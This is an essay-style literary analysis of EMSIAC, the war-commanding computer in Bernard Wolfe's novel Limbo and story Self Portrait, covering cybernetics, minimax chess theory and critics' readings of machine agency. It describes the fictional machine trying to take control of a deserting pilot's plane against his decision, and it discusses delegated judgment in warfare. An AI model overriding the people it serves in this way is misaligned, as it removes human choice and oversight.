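# EMSIAC in Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo": the war computer and delegated judgment

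## What is EMSIAC, and where did Wolfe get the idea?

EMSIAC is the name of two fictional computers in *Limbo* (1952), a satirical novel by the American writer Bernard Wolfe. The novel describes a past Third World War between East and West in which each side had its own EMSIAC, and the computers, rather than generals, sent the armies their orders. Wolfe modelled the name on ENIAC, a real military computer that the American public first saw in 1946. He had already tried out the idea, under the spelling "Emsiac", in the short story *Self Portrait* (1951), where he worked out step by step how a chess-playing machine might become a supreme commander.

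### Wolfe and his novel

Wolfe (1915–1985) took a degree in psychology at Yale and in 1937 spent eight months in Mexico as secretary and bodyguard to Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary. During the Second World War he wrote about science for *Popular Science Monthly* and for *Mechanix Illustrated*, which he later edited. In 1950 he entered analysis with Edmund Bergler, whose theory that people unconsciously seek their own suffering recurs throughout *Limbo*. It was his only science fiction novel. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in its entry "Wolfe, Bernard", calls it perhaps the finest novel of ideas that the genre produced in the 1950s. The entry also notes that the 1961 Penguin paperback, titled *Limbo '90*, is abridged, so page numbers differ between editions.

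The hero is Dr Martine, a military brain surgeon. The critic Mike Ryder recounts in *EMSIAC Wars* (2020) that on 19 October 1972 Martine steals a plane, smashes the EMSIAC printer on board and flees to a small island in the Indian Ocean. He stays eighteen years, marries, and performs lobotomies on islanders who show signs of aggression. In 1990 a party of athletes with artificial arms and legs lands there, and Martine goes home to see what has become of the world.

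Both American coasts are in ruins. In the surviving part of the country, now called the Inland Strip, and in the rival East Union, men have surgeons remove their limbs as a pledge against war. The movement is called Immob, and Martine finds that he is its prophet. He had left behind a war diary full of bitter jokes, including the suggestion that people might volunteer for amputation to avoid the fighting. His colleague Helder found the diary, took the joke seriously and built a social philosophy on it. That philosophy carried Helder to the presidency of the Inland Strip, as Scott Laz explains in his review *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* (2012). Most of the amputees wear artificial limbs stronger than the ones they gave up, and the two powers are at war again before the book ends.

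### Cybernetics and ENIAC

Wolfe drew heavily on cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new science. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener defines it as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings". The word comes from the Greek for steersman, as an essay in The New York Review of Books explains, and steering illustrates the central idea, which engineers call feedback. A helmsman sees the bow drift, turns the wheel, then looks again and adjusts. Wiener had worked on feedback during the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a control system for anti-aircraft guns.

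In his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that the fast computing machine was "an ideal central nervous system to an apparatus for automatic control". Its input need not be numbers, since photoelectric cells or thermometers could serve as its sense organs. Motors could carry out its results, and gauges on the motors could report back to the machine what they had done. EMSIAC has the same outline, with field reports in place of the photoelectric cells and regiments in place of the motors. Wolfe knew the book, which he lists among his sources in the novel's afterword, as the critic N. Katherine Hayles (1999) points out in *How We Became Posthuman*. She calls Wiener the patron saint of *Limbo*.

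EMSIAC's name and military setting come from ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly of the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC with money from the US Army, which wanted a fast calculator for its ballistics laboratory in Maryland. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Flamm's (1988) history of the computer industry, the Army first relied on an electronics group at the National Cash Register company. It turned to Eckert and Mauchly's proposal, which it had previously ignored, only after the Navy took over that group for codebreaking.

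ENIAC only did arithmetic, but people were already imagining computers in command. Ryder mentions a January 1950 *Time* cover that shows a computing machine dressed as a naval officer, reading ticker tape and giving orders.

### Game theory and the chess machine

Chess is the step between a machine that does arithmetic and one that commands. The theory behind it is game theory, the mathematics of choosing a move when the result also depends on what an opponent chooses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out this theory in a 1944 book. In game theory, a "strategy" is a rule that picks a move in any possible position. Chess is an especially clear case because it involves no dice and each player knows every move so far. If both sides play perfectly, any position is therefore either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

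Wiener asked in a note at the end of *Cybernetics* "whether it is possible to construct a chess-playing machine", and whether the ability to play marks an essential difference between machine and mind (quoted in MIT Libraries, 2011).

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how such a machine could choose its moves. Perfect play was hopeless. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) he reckoned that a typical game allows about 10^120 continuations, so that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to find its first move. His alternative was to look only a few moves ahead and give each resulting position P a score, f(P). The score counts material (a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, a pawn 1) and adjusts for things such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The machine assumes that the opponent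 will always pick the reply that lowers the score most, and it chooses the move whose worst outcome is best:

max over i of [ min over j of f(P_ij) ]

Here P_ij is the position after the machine's move i and the opponent's reply j. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the first. Every step of the calculation assumes that the opponent will reply, which bears on how Wolfe's machines fail.

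Shannon himself also hinted at military uses. He opened the paper by conceding that chess was perhaps "of no practical importance", then listed eight kinds of machine to which the work might lead, including machines that translate languages, route telephone calls and orchestrate a melody. The sixth was "machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations". He thought all eight were possible in the immediate future. He again presented chess as practice for more useful problems in *A Chess-Playing Machine*, which he wrote for general readers, also in 1950, so a novelist could find the idea without a technical library.

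The word "simplified" matters in that sentence, because war has no agreed list of legal moves and commanders hide their forces from each other. Shannon gave Kriegspiel (German for "war game") as an example of a game without perfect information. It is a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces.

### From chess to war in "Self Portrait"

Wolfe dropped the qualification. *Self Portrait* is written as the diary of Oliver Parks, a smug and ambitious engineer, during the last months of 1959. Parks has just joined the Institute for Advanced Cybernetics Studies at Princeton, a fictional body that has taken over Einstein's old institute and cleared out the poets and Egyptologists. His job is to build artificial legs for Kujack, a veteran who lost his own to a land mine in Korea, but he really wants a place in "MS", the secret section that nobody may discuss.

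Parks learns what MS is from two conversations. On 25 October, the head of the institute lets slip that Parks's old acquaintance Len Ellsom is there because of his work on a robot chess player, which Washington classified as soon as it played well. Parks guesses that the chess player has led to a mechanical brain for military strategy. Two nights later Ellsom, drunk in a bar, tells him the whole history.

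Ellsom's account of the machine's origins begins with real people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed games of every kind. (Ellsom, who scrambles his words when he drinks, calls them "Von Morgan and Neumanstern".) Drawing on their theory, Wiener then announced that a machine could play better-than-average chess, and around 1949 or 1950 Shannon set out to prove him right by building one. The rest is Wolfe's invention. Ellsom joins Shannon at Bell in 1953. The first machine can beat a poor player but is no match for an expert, so the engineers keep improving its ability to anticipate. Meanwhile, Washington takes over the project. In 1955 the machine plays the world champion, Fortunescu, in front of a delegation of senior officers, and beats him for four hours without losing a game.

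As Ellsom reports their thinking, the officers see mechanised war as only the most complicated game yet invented, a kind of chess with the world's population for pawns. They think controlling it has become "too damned involved for any number of human brains", so the General Staff must be mechanised like everything else. The Pentagon therefore orders a machine that can oversee a manoeuvre, later perhaps a campaign, and ultimately perhaps a global war. The machine is to apply Wiener's control loop to a whole army by taking in reports from all units on all fronts, continually revising an overall strategy and sending each unit its tactical orders.

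In Ellsom's explanation, the generals give up command because they can no longer keep pace. Their reason is administrative, and the story involves no mad scientist or power-hungry machine. Earlier mechanisation made war too complicated for people, so the remedy is to mechanise the people's part as well. The chess match is weak evidence for this remedy. Beating Fortunescu proves that the machine can handle a game with fixed rules and every piece in view, but the officers treat it as proof that the machine can handle war, which has neither. Nobody in the bar raises this objection. Parks is thrilled by what he considers a marvellous tool, while Ellsom, who helped to build it, is frightened.

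Ellsom adds that Wiener "warned this might happen, and he was right". The remark fits the real Wiener, who refused to do any more military research after 1945, as Hayles describes in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled* (1999). In 1954, two years after *Limbo* appeared, he told an audience of physicians that computers could take over many human decisions and that people must not let machines become their masters.

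### International Mushroom Day

The name "Emsiac" comes from Ellsom's friend Steve Lundy, who has no security clearance but worked out the secret by reading. Lundy reasons that once a theory of games exists, somebody can convert an ENIAC into a "Strategy Integrator and Computer". The first two letters presumably stand for "electronic" and "military". Wolfe seems to have based Lundy partly on himself. Lundy is an unattached Greenwich Village reader who goes to sea when he needs money and who fell out with the Communists in Spain by asking about the Moscow Trials. Wolfe had lived in the Village and served in the merchant marine, and while working for Trotsky he was a liaison with the commission that investigated the trials.

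Parks has suggested that the strategy machine might abolish war. Lundy agrees, in his own way. He imagines that every industrial country builds an Emsiac, just as each raced for the atom bomb, and that the machines turn out about equally good. When countries A and B are close to war, each asks its Emsiac for the best date to begin hostilities. Equal machines will give the same date, and diplomats can settle any small discrepancy. On that day, which Lundy calls International Mushroom Day, crowds gather around the machine in each capital for speeches, pageants and choral singing, then withdraw to a safe distance. Each country's leading cyberneticists take off in planes and drop all their atom and hydrogen bombs on their own Emsiac. Afterwards everybody goes back to work on new bombs and a new machine, and in a few years they do it again.

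The joke's logic is similar to a point Shannon made about chess. He wrote that two players with unlimited intellects would sit down and look over the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or offer a draw. If both sides can calculate the whole game, playing it is a formality. Lundy applies this idea to war but keeps the formality as a public holiday.

Parks is not amused. He asks what guarantee there is that country B would not make a show of destroying one Emsiac and one stock of bombs while hiding others, in which case country A might be throwing away all its defences. The objection is sound on its own terms. It is the Kriegspiel problem again, since the scheme works only if each side can see all of the other's pieces. Lundy's plan has no inspectors, and the side that cheats wins everything. But Parks has answered a satire as though it were a policy proposal, and Ellsom calls him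 a Boy Scout before passing out.

### From the story to the novel

Three weeks later, while drinking in the fitting room, Ellsom and Kujack come up with a second scheme. They decide that war is a steamroller because nobody consults the people it flattens. They propose that the two sides instead pool their Emsiacs, calculate how many dead, blind and limbless a real war would produce, and call for volunteers to fill the quotas. Security men soon arrest Ellsom and Lundy, and then Kujack. Parks informs on Ellsom, shows off Kujack's new legs to the newsreels and applies for a transfer to MS.

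Wolfe carried this speech over into *Limbo* almost unchanged. The diary passage that Laz quotes has the same steamroller, the phrase about Marx "corrected by Freud" and the distribution of wounds to each according to his masochistic need. Two drunks entertain each other with the speech in the story, but in the novel Martine writes it down and Helder, who misses the irony as Parks does and has far more power, puts it into practice.

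The novel also keeps a shorter version of the machine's origin in chess. In a diary passage that Ryder quotes, Martine recalls how "games specialists" turned ENIAC into a chess champion. The remaining problem, getting from chess strategy to military strategy, was "licked by the mid-sixties". That date fits the earlier story, *Self Portrait*, in which the project is still unfinished in 1959. There, Emsiac is a classified goal and is never shown running. In the novel, both sides have a working EMSIAC by the time Martine writes. He is in the middle of Africa with his medical crew, taking instructions from one EMSIAC by ticker tape, while another on the far side of the world sends instructions to the enemy.

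## How do the two machines run the war, and why does it stop?

In Martine's war diary, each side has one EMSIAC, which works out the moves and prints them on ticker tape for people to carry out. Laz writes that both sides have turned over all military decisions to the machines, which leaves no general between the computer and the crew.

EMSIAC detects when a plane leaves its post without permission, so information must also travel to the machine, as in the Pentagon's plan in *Self Portrait*.

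Surgeons are as much a part of EMSIAC's system as riflemen, since they keep it supplied with soldiers. Martine describes his work as "patching skulls and guts together". Ryder observes that he works robotically, much like the soldiers on his operating table, who go back out to fight once he has repaired them.

### Babyface

The diary's main example of an obedient man is a bomber pilot whom Martine calls Babyface. He is already world-famous when he arrives at the field hospital with terrible injuries, and Martine and his colleague Helder fight to save his life. Ryder calls him one of the greatest mass murderers of all time, and "as much a machine as the EMSIAC that guides him". Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (24)*, lists Paris, London and Rome among the cities the war wipes out.

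Martine cannot understand how a man comes to do such things, so he writes imaginary conversations with his patient. According to Griffin's *Limbo by Bernard Wolfe* (2019), Helder read this dialogue about technocratic culture and the masochistic impulse without noticing its irony.

Babyface, whose real name is Theo, survives and becomes a faithful apostle of Immob. His career shows what obedience produces better than the death toll alone does. He gives Immob's doctrine of total peace the same loyalty he gave the machine that sent him out to bomb, and the doctrine rests on a joke that he has not understood either. When war returns in 1990 and Helder confesses that he has been stockpiling weapons, Theo kills him and escapes with Martine. Griffin describes Theo at this point as only partially reformed. His habit of following orders outlasted EMSIAC by eighteen years.

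### Starting the war and conducting it

Summaries of *Limbo* often attribute the war to the computers. *Nuclear Holocausts*, Brians's bibliography of atomic war in fiction, describes "an abortive nuclear war caused by computers". Ryder writes that the two EMSIACs "lead the world into war" and then conduct it like a giant game of chess. Griffin's phrase, "computerized nuclear war", does not specify whether the computers caused it.

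The passages that Ryder quotes from the novel support only the second half of his statement. None of them shows an EMSIAC choosing to start the war. When Martine describes the ticker tape, the war is already under way and the machines are issuing orders. A later passage, on how the war ends, calls each EMSIAC "a chess player and nothing but a chess player", a role that does not include deciding whether there will be a match. Martine's remark that the big EMSIAC pooled everybody's "little wars" into one big one comes closest to blaming the machine for starting the war, but even there the little wars come first.

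Some of the confusion comes from the characters. The postwar public believes the machines started the war, and Ryder reports that belief when he writes of the machines "they had blamed for starting World War III". Whether the blame is fair is a separate question from what the machines did.

A machine could also have a role between starting a war and only running it. In Lundy's scheme for International Mushroom Day, humans decide to fight and a machine sets only the timing. The quoted passages show two machines conducting a war. They do not show an arrangement like Lundy's in the novel, but they do not exclude one.

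### 19 October 1972

Martine deserts on what he calls the day "my unrobotized side, said no". He steals a plane from the air base where he is stationed. When EMSIAC orders him to stop, he wrecks its equipment on board and flies on, getting clear just before a bombing raid hits the base. Laz specifies that the raid is a nuclear attack.

The critics differ over what Martine breaks. Ryder says he smashes the EMSIAC printer inside the plane. Hayles says the computer tries to return the plane to base, and he rips out the circuit cables and destroys the "communication-control box". Both accounts could be right if the same device delivered the messages and worked the controls, though neither critic quotes the scene. The box's name supports that reading, since Wiener defined cybernetics in terms of control and communication.

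The difference affects what kind of power EMSIAC has. If it only prints orders, a pilot can ignore them, but if it also steers the plane, he has to disable it to refuse. The war is usually described as one in which people obey printed orders they could have ignored. If Hayles's version is the fuller one, Martine's case is at least one exception, because EMSIAC could steer his plane back after he refused the printed order, although it could not stop him from disabling it by hand at the cables.

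Hayles notes that going back would have meant almost certain death, and she calls the machine's attempt mindless. EMSIAC may have failed to anticipate the raid, though anticipation is the skill that the engineers in *Self Portrait* spent years improving. Or it may have predicted the raid and tried to send the plane back anyway, as a chess player may sacrifice a pawn. Neither critic settles which explanation is right, but under both, Martine had acted without the machine's orders.

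The story is least clear about what happens next. Laz writes that the desertion set off a chain of events that led to both the end of the war and the new pacifist philosophy. The philosophy came out of the diary Martine left behind, but Laz does not list the steps that ended the war. Ryder agrees that EMSIAC's downfall begins with the desertion, but complains that readers are left to wonder how one deserter could cause it. Neither says who disabled the first machine, or how. Their accounts establish only that Martine leaves, then one EMSIAC goes out of action, and then the other stops.

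### A two-handed game

Wolfe does explain the second halt. Each EMSIAC could cope with any situation as long as it faced an opponent with "similar statistical preferences and revulsions". Its designers had built it for "a two-handed game, not solitaire", and had never prepared it for an opponent being "suddenly eliminated from the picture altogether".

A small game shows how a machine could fail in this way. The game is only an illustration and does not come from the novel. Suppose that a war computer has two possible moves, Advance and Hold, and that the value of each depends on what the enemy does at the same moment:

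| Machine's move | Enemy attacks | Enemy defends |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 3 | −1 |
| Hold | 0 | 1 |

Advancing pays well against an enemy who has left his own lines to attack, and it costs something against one who has dug in. Let p be the chance that the enemy attacks, so that 1 − p is the chance that he defends. The average result of each move is then:

Advance: 3p − 1(1 − p) = 4p − 1

Hold: 0p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

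Advance is better when 4p − 1 is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 2/5. If the machine estimates from its records that the enemy attacks six times in ten, Advance averages 1.4 and Hold 0.4, so it advances. If the estimate is two times in ten, the averages are −0.2 and 0.8, so it holds. The machine can choose without understanding the war because it needs only a figure for p, which it gets from the enemy's "preferences and revulsions".

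If there is no enemy, the machine cannot apply its rule, because there is no p to compare with 2/5. The table has no column for an enemy who neither attacks nor defends. Setting p to zero would not represent this case, since a p of zero describes an enemy who is certain to defend, and the machine would respond by holding.

The cautious rule that Shannon proposed for chess fails at the same point. A machine using it would compare the worst result of each move, −1 for Advance and 0 for Hold, and choose Hold. But each worst result comes from the enemy's most damaging reply, so without replies the machine cannot rank the moves.

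The fighting in *Limbo* stops because the armies have become used to waiting for orders on the computers' tape. One side has lost its machine and the other side's machine has nothing to print, so neither army has orders to carry out. Soldiers with weapons and a grudge could carry on without a computer, but the same obedience that made Babyface so destructive makes peace possible here.

### Ryder's objections

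Ryder thinks this logic is flawed. He first objects that war is not chess, because no two sides in a real war have equal forces on a perfectly even battlefield. That is true, but it weakens the argument only slightly, since a chess program can play from a position in which it is a queen down, and the small game above does not require equal armies. The reasoning of Wolfe's machines depends more narrowly on an opponent who chooses the way they do.

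His next, more serious point is that a war machine's purpose is to win, so if one EMSIAC goes down and cripples the side that relied on it, the surviving machine should press on to victory. In the illustration, this can be fixed by adding a column headed "enemy gone", with 5 for Advance and 0 for Hold. Any competent designer would include it, since every game player knows that the other side may collapse. Chess ends in checkmate, and a player who walks away from the board loses when his time runs out.

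Ryder does not mention a further problem: destroying the enemy's computer leaves the enemy's troops in the field. The surviving EMSIAC should still receive reports about them, but they would no longer behave as if another EMSIAC were directing them. The surviving machine would probably keep estimating p from the records of an opponent that no longer existed, and it would keep printing orders, many of them bad, for a long time rather than stopping cleanly as it does in Wolfe's novel.

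Ryder also asks why neither of these supposedly omniscient machines foresaw its own destruction or tried to prevent it. Each sits in a single, isolated place, more like a human brain than a network, so one blow can destroy it. The chess comparison helps Wolfe here, because a player defends the king on the board, but nothing in the rules of chess tells him to protect his own chair. A machine that only plays chess would guard whatever its builders had listed as a piece. If they left the machine itself off the list, it would have no reason to protect itself, however well it played. The negligence would then be the fault of the people who installed the computer, but negligence on this scale is hard to believe of generals, who usually think about the safety of headquarters. Wolfe had certainly thought of the machine as a target, because in *Self Portrait* Lundy's whole festival consists of bombing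 it.

Ryder suggests that the flaws may be intentional, since Wolfe writes relatively little about the mechanics of computer war and a great deal about the people who obey without question. On this reading, the absurd halt is part of a joke about people who build fallible machines, hand them the war, and then blame them for it. Ryder adds that the EMSIACs behave almost as if they wanted to die, like their masochistic makers. The missing piece on the board explains the same behaviour without assuming that the machines have wishes.

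Evidence from outside the story supports the satirical reading. Laz quotes Wolfe's afterword, which describes all writing about some coming year as "essentially satiric (today-centered)" and denies that it can be a blueprint of the future. Brians relays a 1964 report in *Analog* by the reviewer Schuyler Miller that Wolfe meant *Limbo* as a parody of science fiction themes and was amazed when people took it seriously. But neither remark mentions the halt, and any plot hole could be excused as satire.

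Better evidence comes from the officers in *Self Portrait*, who took a chess victory as proof that a machine could run a war. In *Limbo* the war ends because the computer is only a chess player. The halt completes the joke about the officers' mistake, which works only if the machine lacks what a real war machine would need. Ryder's point about victory therefore applies to the fictional generals, who chose the wrong machine, more than to Wolfe. The plot also needs a halt because Immob requires two exhausted powers that can compete at the Olympics and distrust each other, and an outright victory would have left only one.

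Ryder counts the single, isolated brain as a design fault, but it also makes it possible to stop the first war. At the closing ceremony in 1990, the East Union's athletes reveal artificial arms that end in guns and open fire on the Inland Strip's officials. Hayles points out that by then Martine can no longer disable the circuit by ripping out cables, because the weapons are part of the men.

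## Is EMSIAC an agent or an amplifier of human aims?

In *Self Portrait*, Wolfe gave the two sides of this question to two engineers, Len Ellsom and Oliver Parks. Ellsom tells Parks that he has been drinking for three years because of the chess machine's victory. He plays so badly that a five-year-old could beat him, yet he helped build the champion of the world. He says his brain "has given birth to a brain" that can do things his own never could, and this terrifies him. Parks sees no problem. He replies that Ellsom made the machine, so "no matter what it does, it's only an extension of you", and Ellsom should be proud.

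An agent pursues its own aims, while an amplifier only carries out human aims on a larger scale. Ellsom's fear is about ability, but a machine can outdo its maker without having aims of its own. For example, the motor-driven legs that Parks builds in his laboratory for the veteran Kujack kick a football ninety-three yards, a world record. Kujack still decides when to kick, using push buttons in his jacket pocket.

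Parks's argument is no better. If making something made it an extension of its maker "no matter what it does", children would be extensions of their parents, and Ellsom has just spoken of giving birth. Parks also likens the strategy machine to his legs, overlooking that the Pentagon wants the machine so that nobody has to decide on each order.

Wolfe makes Parks a fool and a careerist, so the story is hardly an endorsement of his view. After Parks testifies against Ellsom, he complains in his diary that Ellsom showed "a lack of consideration" by putting him in an ethical spot. He treats his own testimony as something that happened to him, which makes him a poor judge of who should answer for a machine. His view could still be right, and Martine reaches a similar conclusion in *Limbo*, without the pride. Martine thinks the war computer is an extension of the people who made it, and that this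 is what is wrong with it.

### The machine as ruler

One reason to call EMSIAC an agent is that its orders come off the tape and nobody in the chain of command countermands them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the war as "triggered and governed by Computers", and Ryder at one point uses the phrase "computer overlord". In his war diary, Martine describes a world of robotised industry, culture and war, with EMSIAC ruling over "the whole shebang".

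Martine's escape is better evidence than any of these descriptions. If EMSIAC tried to fly his plane back to base, as in Hayles's version, it was pursuing a goal and acted against him when he got in the way. Its builders may have given it the goal of winning, but they did not choose the means. If both sides really handed over all military decisions, as Laz writes, then no general picked the cities that Babyface destroyed.

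Choosing means is still different from having aims. A chess program may surprise its programmer by sacrificing its queen, but it does so to reach the checkmate he specified. None of the passages that the critics quote shows an EMSIAC pursuing anything beyond the war its builders gave it. The end of the war also counts against the idea of a ruler, because the surviving EMSIAC stopped once its rival was gone, though a machine with ambitions of its own would have had plenty left to do.

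### Little EMSIACs

Martine believes that EMSIAC magnified what was already in people. Looking back, he decides that everyone he knew and cared about was one of many "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains", and that the big EMSIAC only pooled their small wars. He includes himself, citing his life with his first wife, Irene.

The novel describes one of these small wars in detail. As Hayles recounts, Martine's college roommate Helder gave a fiery speech at a peace rally, went home with a nurse named Rosemary and raped her when she refused sex. She killed herself, and Martine reluctantly gave Helder an alibi that saved him from prosecution. Helder, who later led a worldwide peace movement, was therefore violent before he served under a computer, and Martine had already helped him escape blame.

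In a diary passage that Ryder quotes, Martine writes that EMSIAC has "robbed" man of his decision and "made" him a slave of his destiny. Martine himself put the two verbs in inverted commas, which withdraws the accusation, because people built the machine and then chose to obey it.

Helder took Martine's joke about voluntary amputation as a serious proposal and acted on it. He published Martine's notebook with a commentary that Hayles calls "flat-footed" and self-serving. Laz notes that Martine likens the joke to *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's satirical pamphlet recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food.

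His movement, Immob, took as its emblem a man under a steamroller. In one slogan, quoted in *The Cyborg, Cyberspace, and North American Science Fiction* (Proietti, 1998), the movement promised to "dodge the steamroller", as if the danger came from outside. Near the end of the novel, Martine places the danger inside people: "Everybody has his own built-in steamroller."

Immob also came to blame the human hand. In another passage that Proietti quotes, a believer says that a real hand "always wants to make a fist", while an artificial one comes off with a single yank, so the brain stays in charge. This repeats the mistake about EMSIAC on a smaller scale by again placing aggression in a part that people can remove.

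Events in the novel contradict the believer. Hayles points out that the artificial limbs tend to go out of control and smash things when their wearers are tense. Similarly, when Martine cut out aggression in the lobotomies he performed on his island, his patients also lost erotic feeling and creativity. He concluded that these impulses come in pairs and that no surgeon can remove one without the other.

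### Psychic masochism

Martine uses the theory of "psychic masochism" held by Edmund Bergler, Wolfe's psychoanalyst, to explain why people would build the thing they complain about.

In Bergler's theory, a baby feels all-powerful until he is humiliated to discover that his mother is a separate person who can refuse him. He cannot prevent her refusals, so he learns to take an unconscious pleasure in them. As an adult he unknowingly keeps arranging to be hurt. He provokes an injury, attacks whoever seems to have caused it, and then pities himself. Bergler regarded the attack as "pseudo-aggression", a show of anger that hides the wish for the injury from both the sufferer and everyone else.

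The pattern requires someone else to blame, and for Martine that is EMSIAC. He writes in the diary that people had to invent it so they could go on feeling sorry for themselves. A computer that issues every order suits this purpose well because a soldier can see it as a completely external force.

Martine also writes that technology has succeeded in turning the outside world into "a very real steamroller". By his account, people who once only imagined they were helpless have built something that can actually crush them. Even if self-pity explains why they built EMSIAC, the bombs are real, and the explanation does not settle what the machine does once it is running.

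### The machine as scapegoat

Ryder develops Martine's point about blame. He draws on *Violence and the Sacred* (1972), the French critic René Girard's study of ritual sacrifice as a means of social control. Girard argues that a community protects its members from one another by turning their violence on a substitute, a "sacrificeable" victim whose guilt or innocence does not matter. The substitution works only if the participants partly misunderstand it. They must keep some sense of whom the victim replaces, but the ritual fails if they see clearly what they are doing.

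In Ryder's application, the war's survivors treat EMSIAC as the victim. They first have to give it human qualities, since a mere appliance cannot be guilty. But if the machine is human enough to be guilty, it is no guiltier than the people who built and obeyed it. Ryder thinks Martine is the only character who notices this contradiction.

A scene in the field hospital supports him. While operating to save the life of the pilot Babyface, Martine reflects that at such a time a man "needs some living thing to blame", and that he will be the pilot's "personal EMSIAC for the moment". By this point "EMSIAC" has become a word for anyone who takes the blame, whatever they have done.

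Girard's theory fits less well in other respects. The victim in his theory diverts violence that would otherwise fall on the community, whereas the survivors in *Limbo* blame EMSIAC after the bombs have fallen. International Mushroom Day in *Self Portrait* fits better because the two countries bomb their machines instead of each other.

EMSIAC did print the orders, so blaming it is not arbitrary. Ryder is inconsistent about this. He writes that the two computers lead the world into war, but also that people blame them for "crimes they simply did not commit". A more defensible version of his reading would be that the machines did run the war, and that the people who built and obeyed them use this fact to leave out their own part in it.

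### A war without a computer

The fighting of 1990 tests the public's belief that the machines were to blame. If EMSIAC caused war, a world without it should have a good chance of peace, especially one where the two powers compete at the Olympics instead of in battle.

In Hayles's account, this peace breaks down over columbium, a rare metal that both powers need for their artificial limbs. The East Union accuses the Inland Strip of hoarding the world's supply. The Strip has usually dominated the Games with its better technology, but this time the East Union's athletes win every event. Their leader, Vishinu, announces that the victory entitles his country to all the columbium. His athletes then open fire, and Helder strikes back at once from his secret stockpile. Nobody consults an EMSIAC, and Martine concludes that "Helder had become EMSIAC".

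This shows that people can start a war without a computer, as readers in 1952 already knew, but the computers may still have contributed to the earlier war. The motive for the new war is more revealing, because it comes from a measure meant to prevent war. The two sides are fighting over columbium, which they need only for the artificial limbs that replaced the ones they cut off for the sake of peace.

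Ryder takes Martine's remark about Helder to mean that the president is as bad as the machines, or worse. The word "become" suggests something more. If everyone is already a little EMSIAC, Helder was one as a student. He has since gained the big EMSIAC's position, in which one source gives the orders and a whole population carries them out. He also shares the machine's narrowness, since he built a society on a joke by taking every word of it literally. On this reading, either a computer or a president can fill the position, and most of the amplification comes from the population's obedience.

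### What survives without Bergler

Bergler's theory has long been discredited, as Ryder acknowledges in a note. One weakness is that it treats protest against an injury as a cover for wanting it, so no protest can count as evidence against the theory. Applied to war, it also implies that the people in the bombed cities wanted to be bombed. Kujack mocks this idea in *Self Portrait* when he complains that the land mine never asked which part of him he would prefer to lose.

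Without Bergler's theory, the claim that people invented EMSIAC in order to pity themselves has little support. Wolfe had already given a simpler reason in the story, where the generals want a machine because war has become too complicated for them. The rest of Martine's case does not need the theory. People built the computers, obeyed them, and afterwards found it comfortable to blame them. The wish to avoid guilt is an ordinary motive that does not have to be traced to early childhood.

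Martine eventually resists that wish in his own case. In a line that Proietti quotes, he admits that he cannot "entirely dodge the responsibility" for Immob, because he made the jokes, even though he never intended anyone to act on them and could not have foreseen what Helder would do. By the same standard, EMSIAC's builders must answer for orders they neither wrote nor foresaw. Parks should have concluded this from his remark about extensions, but he mentioned only pride.

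### The trouble with Martine's account

Bergler's influence also shapes whom the novel blames. Bergler located the first injury in the baby's relation to his mother, so Martine's search for the origin of violence keeps leading back to women. Hayles shows that the narrator insists women initiate sexual violence even when men rape them. Martine himself rapes Neen, an artist from the East Union, after she has taken the active part in sex with him, and the narrator claims that she enjoys it in spite of herself. Martine calls almost every woman he sleeps with frigid, including Irene, whose marriage to him was his example of a little war.

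The novel puts much of the blame on wives and mothers, despite its seemingly even-handed idea that everyone is a little EMSIAC. Ryder lists misogyny among the book's faults but doesn't connect it to his argument about scapegoats, though it may be the clearest case of scapegoating. Martine recognizes that people who blame a machine are making excuses, but then blames women in much the same way. Hayles finds the text more ambiguous than its narrator's claims, since the amputated men sometimes seem to be forcing women to nurse them.

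Hayles's other criticism concerns the line between people and machines. Martine pictures the two as joined by a hyphen, as in "human-machine", with each half keeping its own identity. If he is right, it makes sense to ask which half an aim came from. Hayles argues that cybernetics instead describes a circuit, and that joining a circuit changes its parts. Immob's followers say their artificial limbs are detachable, but the sockets in their bodies are permanent, and their society cannot go back to what it was.

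Control in such a circuit, she writes, "is not a localized function but is an emergent property", meaning it comes from the whole arrangement rather than any single part. She is discussing who controls the novel's text, but the remark also fits an army under EMSIAC. Reports from the front shape the machine's orders, the orders shape what the soldiers do, and what they do becomes the next report. After enough rounds, it would be hard to say whether Babyface's readiness to bomb a city began with him or with the tape. This weakens both simple answers, because each assumes that the aim has a single source.

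A machine in that position can also do harm without wanting anything, because it takes the place of people who might have refused. Suppose that an order to bomb a city has to pass through ten officers before it reaches a pilot, and that each officer independently has a one-in-twenty chance of refusing to pass it on. The chance that the order arrives is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If a computer replaces the ten officers, the order always reaches the pilot, who is the only person left to refuse it. The figures are invented, and real officers influence one another, but the example shows how delegation can make a massacre more likely even when nobody's aims have changed. Martine, who received his orders on tape, refused as the pilot could when he deserted.

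"Amplifier" is therefore the better word for EMSIAC, although an amplifier can leave out some of what it receives. Martine believes people are creative and destructive at once, and he says he had cared about the same people whose little wars he describes. The big EMSIAC combined those wars without the caring. It added no aim of its own, but the orders on its tape expressed only a small part of what the people behind it wanted.

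## How far does "Limbo" warn about automated war?

Wolfe titled the afterword to *Limbo* "Author's Notes and Warnings", but he largely undercuts the suggestion of a warning by calling all books about the future satires on the present. Laz quotes him as saying, "What 1990 will really look like I haven't the slightest idea." Wolfe also calls the novel a grab bag of ideas that were in circulation around 1950.

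This rules out reading EMSIAC as a forecast. Wolfe did not predict that computers would command armies by 1972, so neither their failure to do so nor a later weapon's resemblance to EMSIAC shows how well he foresaw the future.

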